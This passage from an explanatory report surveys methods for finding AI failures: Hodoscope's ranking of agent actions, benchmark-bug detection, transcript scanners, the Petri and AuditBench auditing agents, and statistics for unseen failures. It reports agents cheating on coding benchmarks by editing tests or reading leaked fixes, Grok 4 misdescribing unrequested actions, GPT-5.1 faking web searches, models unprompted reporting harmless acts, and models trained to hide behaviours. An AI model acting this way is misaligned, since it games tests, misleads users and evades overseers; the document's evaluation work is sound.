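To estimate how much reading the tool saves, Zhong and colleagues wrote a strict rule for each benchmark that marks clear-cut misbehaviour, such as editing a test file. They measured how far down the ranked list the first marked action appeared and compared that with a random order. The table gives averages over ten repeats, each using a random half of the actions.

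| Benchmark | Share of actions marked | First marked action, random order | Ranked without comparing groups | Full Hodoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 6th | 1st | 1st |
| SWE-bench (IQuest) | 3.3% | 29th | 4th | 3rd |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 91st | 62nd | 4th |

The claimed 6- to 23-fold saving comes from dividing the random column by the last column, which gives 6, about 10 and about 23. The fourth column shows how well the tool did when it favoured dense areas within one group and ignored the other groups. This worked about as well as the full method on two of the three benchmarks, so comparing groups, the method's central idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench.

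These figures come from a simulation, not from timing people. The simulation assumes that a reviewer recognises misbehaviour on first sight, which is optimistic for a single command that reads a project's history. A cluster of such commands is easier to recognise, so the real saving could be larger. But the ranks apply within a group already known to misbehave, and a reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 models to examine on Commit0 would have more lists to check. In the actual investigations, the researchers needed under ten minutes and at most 12 actions for each discovery, but two of the three had helped create ImpossibleBench and knew a lot about cheating.

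Summarising and embedding 11,855 actions cost only about $35, or 0.3 cents per action. Cheaper models from 2024 produced rankings about as good.

### From a discovery to a judge

Discovered failures can also be added to a judge's instructions. Zhong and colleagues picked six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's clusters and added them to a prompt that already told the judge to look for cheating. The table below gives the AUC, which is the chance that a judge rates a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. The last column gives the share of cheating runs that the judge caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs.

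| Judge | AUC before and after | Cheating caught before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619, 0.684 | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679, 0.712 | 36%, 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905, 0.907 | 71%, 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967, 0.926 | 86%, 58% |

The examples helped the two weakest judges somewhat but made the best judge noticeably worse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples made the stronger model focus on particular tricks instead of using its own broader reasoning. They tried only one set of examples, so another set might do better. Still, in these results, choosing a stronger judge helped far more than giving examples to a weak one.

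### Faults that every group shares

If all three models in the invented example had a density of 6, the difference for each would be 6 − (6 + 6)/2 = 0, and the area would look as ordinary as one where every agent opens files. The leak in Commit0 stood out because MiniMax-M2.5 used it much more than most models. If all 15 models had used it equally, comparing them would not have revealed it.

A searcher can sometimes get around this by comparing different groups. Commands that read a project's history might still have stood out if the same models had used them much less on other benchmarks. But comparing models or tasks can't reveal a habit that every model has on every task. The overconfident final reports that Greenblatt describes could be such a habit.

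Hodoscope also examines only tool calls, so it is poorly suited to finding failures to act. For example, when GPT-5 never issued the command to transfer an airline customer, there was no action to map. A fault that occurs in only one run also usually won't form a visible cluster.

### Questions that better models get wrong

Comparison can also find faults in a test, using only the scores. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, begin with an assumption behind any benchmark that reports only an average: that the average captures everything about a model's ability that the benchmark measures. If this is true, and a model's answers don't otherwise influence one another, the chance that model i answers question j correctly must follow the Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing:

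P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. A higher θᵢ raises the chance of success on every question, so across many models, right answers to one question should correlate with right answers to the others. A question that doesn't fit this pattern is suspicious.

For example, suppose four models score 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% overall, and only the two weakest get a certain question right. The correlation between success on that question and the overall score is −0.95. Either the question is faulty or it measures something else.

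Truong and colleagues applied this idea to nine benchmarks, and reviewers, mostly specialists in the subject, checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each. One question asked for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", even though the question gave prices with two decimal places. In a Thai exam, the software that scanned the pages into text apparently misread the numeral seven as the similar-looking three, which removed the right answer from the options.

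On the benchmark where the method worked best, the reviewers confirmed flaws in 84% of the flagged questions, or 42 of 50. Stanford HAI's own summary, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), presents "more than eight-in-ten" as the result for all nine benchmarks, but the paper says "up to 84%". Even a lower rate would be useful. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an earlier revision had marked only 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and the new method led a reviewer to 16 more. Such corrections can change model rankings substantially. After the earlier revision, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest among the tested models to second.

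The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, but it needs answers from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. They also tried using OpenAI's o1 to check questions before an expert does. Of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, 30 were invalid, nearly all because of the grader, and Truong and colleagues report 98% precision for o1. That figure can't be precision, because with 30 invalid questions even one false alarm would reduce precision to 97% or less. It is probably the share of all 100 questions that o1 judged correctly.

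This method has the same weakness as Hodoscope. If every model gets a question wrong because the answer key is wrong, the scores on that question don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything.

A question flagged as suspicious may also have exposed a real weakness in the better models. One such question, from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, uses heavy Australian slang to ask for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that took "bird" literally scored better, so the reviewer classed the question as ambiguous. But the models that understood the request apparently scored worse because they wrote the stereotype, which is the failure the test was meant to detect. Rewording the question in plain English would be better than deleting it, because deletion would remove the evidence against these models along with the unfair advantage for those that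 misread it.

### Searching for a behaviour someone can describe

Once a reader has named a failure, software can search for it in far more transcripts than anyone could read. Inspect Scout, from the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Meridian Labs, does this with *scanners*, each of which takes part of a transcript and returns a label, a count or a score. Some scanners only match text, such as the error message "command not found", while others use a judge. The institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools.

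A few design choices make a judge-based scanner more trustworthy. *Seven simple steps* recommends that the judge explain its decision before it gives a grade. It also recommends that the judge cite the relevant lines, because judges sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. The guide also suggests adding an "other" category with a written explanation, which gives the scanner some chance of finding a problem that its author didn't list.

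Docent, a tool from the research group Transluce, accepts broader questions, such as why an agent tends to fail, and can then group the failures and build judges to count them. In an early demonstration on InterCode, a benchmark that includes hacking tasks, Docent revealed that agents were trying to use software packages that weren't installed. According to Transluce, adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. *Seven simple steps* credits Docent's developers with finding that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, contained a folder name such as "/benchmark/", from which the model could infer that it was in a test.

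Docent has changed since then. It can help users refine a rubric, which is useful because people can easily recognise "cheating" but struggle to define it precisely enough for a judge that takes every word literally. Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to use the tool. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) presents the current version, in which Docent drafts an analysis plan for the user to check and edit. Transluce's *Docent Agent* explains that the tool's reports cite the runs behind each claim, so users can check the claims against the transcripts. Docent's discoveries show that it can find real problems, but not how many it misses.

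### Checking the judge

Before relying on a scanner's counts, researchers compare its labels with human labels on transcripts from every category, including transcripts the scanner did not flag. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts and people confirm 45. If the failure also occurs in 2% of the other 950, the scanner has missed 19 cases and its sensitivity is 45/64, or about 70%. Someone who checked only the flagged transcripts would find a precision of 90% but would not find the 19 missed cases.

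In the worked example from *Seven simple steps*, a researcher labelled 400 transcripts. Measured against those labels, the judge reached an F1 of 0.998 on whether the agent had refused, or about one mistake, and it chose the right one of the four categories 99% of the time. Refusals are unusually easy to label, however, and the best judge that Deshpande and colleagues tested on subtle reward hacking scored 45% on a similar measure.

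While reviewing this near-perfect result, the researchers noticed that some agents had given up after claiming that the puzzle was unsolvable or the software was broken. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the judge again. Agreement with human labels shows that a judge applies a definition as intended, but somebody had to read the transcripts to discover what the definition left out.

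The researchers checked the revised wording against the same labelled transcripts that had prompted the revision. This makes the second result less convincing, because a rubric can fit the examples its author has studied and fail on new ones. The usual remedy is to set some labelled cases aside. TruLens' *From judge scores to evidence* (2026) describes a small example with three sets. The author used the judge's worst errors on the first set to draft improvements, chose among the drafts on the second, then froze the rubric and tested it on the third. One draft failed at the second stage because it improved one measure but worsened several measures of agreement with people.

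### Auditing agents

An auditing agent creates new conversations instead of searching existing transcripts. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed to Meridian Labs. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

The searcher writes a *seed instruction*, a plain-language description of what to test. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the tested model's standing instructions, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back and try a different approach. A judge then scores each conversation for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and a person reads the most worrying ones. Anthropic's *Petri* explains that so much of this is automated because anyone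 who can test only a handful of behaviours will probably miss much of what matters.

In a first trial with 14 models and 111 seeds, several models reported wrongdoing at fictional companies without being asked. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. It already knew from earlier tests that models might report wrongdoing, but it found that some also report harmless acts by changing one part of the scenario at a time, which is easy when a model builds the scenarios.

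A second version, described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), added 70 seeds and used two auditors and three judges. Each tested model took part in 362 conversations and received 1,086 sets of scores. Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users because, in the transcripts, it did things nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when the user asked.

### How seeds steer an audit

Petri's scores depend heavily on the seeds. A set of seeds with many opportunities to deceive will produce more deception, so Anthropic uses the scores mainly to compare models and calls the mix of seeds "largely arbitrary". When Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic by placing temptations later and among more routine material, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that some models had probably overlooked the temptation.

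The rest of the auditor's instructions can matter just as much. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had Petri auditors try to provoke reward hacking in coding agents, with 20 conversations for each combination of auditor, tested model and instructions. Also giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered the average score, on a scale from 1 to 10, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and tested model, and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Giving the auditor records of the tested model's behaviour on ImpossibleBench raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

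The tested models were the same throughout, so a team that happened to supply the codebase might have reported that the models hardly ever cheated. Most of the rise also appeared when the auditor received only the abstract of the ImpossibleBench paper, without any records. Telling the auditor what kind of cheating to expect apparently helped more than showing it how the model had behaved. Such hints are useful for confirming a suspicion, but much less useful for finding something new. Neither kind of material consistently changed the scores for sycophancy or for obeying harmful instructions.

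Researchers need models with planted faults to measure how often an auditing agent discovers an unknown one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every attempt. It named the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat, and 30.9% of the time when it also had access to the 50 most concerning or bizarre of 106 Petri conversations.

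The agent's results differed widely by behavior, which the averages don't show. With Petri's conversations, it identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified a planted concern for animal welfare only 37 times with Petri's conversations, compared with 60 using chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues blame this lower count on Petri's default seeds, which mostly described opportunities for serious sabotage. Choosing the 50 conversations by how alarming or strange they were may also have filtered out mild remarks about animals.

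The most successful tools used a second model to write many varied prompts, which raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. Most of this gain came from versions trained on documents describing the behaviour, and it largely disappeared for the versions that were hardest to audit. Unlike a real auditor, the investigator knew that a hidden behaviour existed and could make ten guesses. But it was a fairly small model from 2025, so a current one might do better.

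Evaluators can limit the influence of any one seed by rewording it, as *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) did for its 12 coding seeds. Two additions to Petri address other weaknesses. Dish runs audits inside real coding tools, such as Claude Code, with their actual instructions. Bloom generates many scenarios for a single behaviour. These scenarios vary with the starting configuration, so in *Petri Bloom*, Meridian Labs asks researchers to publish that configuration with their results.

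### Deciding that an oddity is a failure

Even when a tool shows a reviewer the relevant action, the reviewer may not see anything wrong. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a command that IQuest-Coder-V1 had used to look up a fix in a project's history. Opus called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after they explained the leak. Its first answer was reasonable, because programmers often read a project's history, and doing so is cheating only if the history contains the answer. A human reviewer would also have needed to know how the benchmark's designers had prepared the project, which the command alone did not show.

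In other cases, people can agree on the facts but disagree about whether they amount to a failure. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Docent traced the drop to time-outs, which ended 49% of the new model's runs and 29% of the old one's. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* attributes the drop to these time-outs and "not performance", but a user waiting for an answer might well consider slowness a performance problem.

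AuditBench includes concern for animal welfare among its planted behaviours, though some users would welcome it. Docent found GPT-4o writing nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeatedly failing at a task. The nonsense is odd, but the run had already gone wrong, and it deserves its own entry only if someone would act on it.

Someone also has to be willing to act on what these methods find. According to Stanford HAI, most benchmark developers responded to Truong and colleagues' work by agreeing that measurements should be more reliable, but many were reluctant to commit to continuous maintenance. Commit0's maintainers accepted Hodoscope's findings, removed the old history and published the lower scores.

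## How can one estimate what the tests have not found?

Commit0's maintainers could repair the leak once someone found it, but doing so gave them no information about how many other faults remained. Four simple calculations give partial answers from a few counts, although AI evaluations often violate their assumptions.

### No failures in n tests

Suppose that a model fails in a share p of conversations, and that an evaluator tests n independent conversations of the same sort. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator wants the largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time:

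(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

Since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n. With 3,000 clean conversations the bound is 0.1%, so 10 million similar conversations could contain up to 10,000 failures. This is usually called "95% confidence", meaning that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%.

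The 3/n approximation is slightly too high for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, found no errors of the relevant kind in 20 trials and reported an exact upper limit of 13.9%, compared with 15% from the approximation.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to public safety benchmarks. A clean result on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench gives a bound of 0.57%. A model that did harm in 0.1% of cases would still get a clean result 59% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 requests, but the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

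Kaur doesn't conclude that these benchmarks are worthless. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 requests is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower one.

The rule gives too low a bound when the tests are not independent. Benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the rest. A rough correction is to divide n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.34%.

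Repeated attempts at one task are an extreme case of this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by developers. One from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, and one from Anthropic counted tasks that the model could attempt 30 times each, so neither number can simply replace n in the formula. A reported "0%" with no denominator is even harder to interpret, since it could mean no failures in ten tests or, after rounding, 40 in 10,000.

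### Failures that the grader misses

If the grader catches only a share s of failures, it will flag a share p × s of conversations. Finding no flags in n conversations therefore limits p × s to 3/n, and p to 3/(ns). With n = 3,000 and s = 0.5, the bound on p doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, or 20,000 failures in 10 million conversations.

An evaluator can estimate s by planting known failures among ordinary transcripts, without telling the grader which they are, and counting how many it flags. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the same practice in software security, where a company inserts flaws to learn how many its testers find. Kaur recommends trying a red-teaming procedure on a model that definitely has the dangerous capability. Developers routinely build such models, but Kaur found they almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them.

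Small numbers of planted failures leave s uncertain. If a grader catches 20 of 40, the 95% interval for s runs from about 34% to 66%, and at the lower end the bound is nearly 0.3%. When OpenAI checked an automated audit against past failures, it knew of only one new kind of misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The audit would have found this before release, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* treats that as limited evidence because the behaviour was fairly common. By the same 5% standard, one success in one attempt rules out only values of s below 5%.

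Planted failures may also be easier to catch than unknown ones, because somebody had to think of them, often the same person who wrote the grader's instructions. Suppose the grader catches 90% of planted failures but only 10% of some subtler kind. An evaluator who used the 90% rate for the subtler kind would report a bound of 0.11%, when the correct bound is 1%.

Sensitivity can also depend on how many faults occur together. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the security flaws in C files with one flaw each but 39% of those in files with nine. This matters more for listing every flaw in a file than for counting flawed files, since finding one flaw is enough to count the file.

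### The chance that the next failure is new

Evaluators can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how likely more searching is to turn up new kinds of failure. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of failures observed. If 200 failures include 18 kinds that occurred once, the chance is about 18/200, or 9%. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the estimate to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on Allied codebreaking at Bletchley Park, which Good published in 1953.

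To see why, imagine adding one more failure to the n already observed. It is new exactly when its kind occurs once in the enlarged set. If the failures arrive in random order, any of the n + 1 could have come last, so the chance that the last one is new equals the expected share of one-time kinds. *Forking* (2026) states this as an exact identity, in which pᵢ is the share of all failures that belong to kind i:

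(expected number of kinds seen once in n + 1 failures) / (n + 1) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n

The right-hand side is the chance that the next failure is of a kind not seen in the first n. In practice, the evaluator uses the n failures already collected, which makes little difference when n is 200.

The 9% is a share of failures, and it could come from one missing kind or from hundreds of very rare ones. A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of missing kinds as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ is the number seen twice. If f₁ is 18 and f₂ is 9, the estimate is 18 missing kinds. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the formula to music, explains that the result is a minimum and depends on what the researcher counts as a "species". An evaluator who lists improper refunds, credits and upgrades separately will have more kinds seen only once than one who groups them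 all as "gave in to the customer".

Good–Turing also assumes that failures occur independently. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* tested the estimate on a million words of text, found it inaccurate, and suggested that this was because words come in clumps. Failures can clump too, as the copies of the viral Midjourney template did in Potts and Sudhof's follow-up sample. If copied prompts made every rare kind of failure appear at least twice in a sample, none would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be zero however many kinds remained unfound. Merging near-duplicates before counting reduces this problem.

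Researchers have used such estimates on language models for somewhat different purposes. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to one prompt could have. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much of a model's knowledge has not appeared in its outputs. It uses a smoothed estimator because the original varies so much from sample to sample.

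### Two searches of the same model

Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, compares two separate searches. Suppose one team finds 40 kinds of failure and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team's list serves as a test of the first team, which found 20 of those 30 kinds, or two-thirds. If the first team also found two-thirds of all kinds, the total is 40 ÷ (2/3) = 60. The general formula is:

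total = (kinds found by team A × kinds found by team B) / kinds found by both

The teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 kinds together, so about 10 remain. Even if every assumption holds, the standard error is about 5, so the number remaining could plausibly be from 0 to 20.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* describes a software version of the method, in which a review team looks for flaws and a testing team then searches the same code, with nobody fixing the flaws in between. The estimate becomes less useful if programmers keep changing the code. The same problem arises with a model that its developer updates every few weeks.

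A more serious problem is that both teams may find the same easy failures. Suppose there are 60 obvious kinds of failure, and the teams, working independently, find about 40 and 30 of them, with 20 in common. These counts give an estimate of 60. If there are also 100 subtle kinds that neither team can recognise, the counts don't change and the estimate is still 60, though the true total is 160.

The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the work, or give the same failure different names, fewer failures will be counted as found by both. With an overlap of 5, the formula would give 240.

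### Judges that make the same mistakes

An evaluation company could use two language models as its two teams, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing two strong models from rival developers therefore doesn't make their errors independent.

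Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, r, into a number of independent votes:

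effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 9 and r = 0.391, that is about 2.2. The dataset contains many ambiguous items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But a different task, choosing the better of two answers, gave nearly the same result, 2.0.

A correlation this large is plausible and would greatly change a capture–recapture estimate. Suppose one team finds 40 kinds of failure and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. If their misses had a correlation of 0.39, the estimated total would be about 112, leaving 62 kinds unseen instead of the 10 estimated when misses are independent. Kohli's judges weren't searching for failures, so 62 is not a better estimate than 10.

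Shared errors weaken a majority vote more than a search that needs only one model to be right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. An evaluator looking for failures could have a person check anything that even one judge flags, and accept more false alarms.

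### Forecasting rare behaviours

A test can also provide information about failures that haven't happened yet if the evaluator measures how close each query came to producing one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model answered each request once, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, but with 10,000 answers to each, 74% did so at least once.

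Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, base their forecasts on each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores in the test and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each one. They then extend the line to predict the elicitation probability of the worst query in a larger deployment.

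This invented example shows what the line implies. The first two rows come from a test with 1,000 queries, and the others are forecasts.

| Worst query in | Chance that it produces the behaviour | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | −6 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | −4 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | −2.67 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | −1.78 |

When the highest probability among the queries is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which is two-thirds here. No query in the test had more than a 0.01% chance of causing the behaviour, but the forecast for a larger number of queries includes one with a 1.7% chance.

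Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That share was 72% across all combinations of test and deployment size, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

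For most of these tests, the researchers measured the chance of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling and judging whole answers. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic to try to forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that a small sample can miss a rare kind of prompt that causes most of the worst results, in which case the line describes only the other prompts. They propose training the model so that its worst behaviour is easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error 14- to 60-fold in two artificial settings.

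Other researchers estimate rare behaviours directly. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the alteration made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of one. This let them estimate harm rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the result applies only to the exact wording tested. A harmless-looking rewording of one request raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

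*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered model by devoting more of its samples to half-written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance of extreme resource use without access to a model's internals, and tests the method on 12 models.

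OpenAI has compared forecasts of misbehaviour with the rates it found after release. To make the forecasts, it took real conversations with earlier models, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most of its forecasts for three GPT-5-series models were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which it forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but which occurred at a rate of 35.2. OpenAI traced most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which it may be able to fix. Across all 20 kinds, however, the forecasts were not clearly more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The method also can't detect failures that never occur in the sample, and a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10%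 chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

### Outside the sample

The four calculations extend what evaluators saw to more situations of the same sort. Suppose that 1% of real conversations are in a language that the test left out, and that the model fails in half of them. Ten million conversations would then include 50,000 failures from this source alone, although 3,000 clean tests seemed to allow at most 10,000 in total. If a share u of real use is unlike anything in the test, the most that an evaluator can claim is:

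failure rate ≤ u + (1 − u) × 3/n

Here that is about 1.1%, and more tests of the same sort would reduce only the second term. It is hard to judge how large u is. Kaur found that prompts within two well-known safety benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real queries. That is partly intentional, because the benchmarks imitate attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

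The calculations also leave out any failure that nobody would recognise. A grader who reads one answer at a time would not recognise ChatGPT's goblin metaphors as a failure, so s is zero and 3/(ns) gives no limit. Two teams reading single answers would both leave the metaphors off their lists, and neither Good–Turing nor capture–recapture would count them among the missing kinds. Jones and colleagues' forecasts have the same problem, because an evaluator has to define a behaviour before measuring how likely each query is to produce it.
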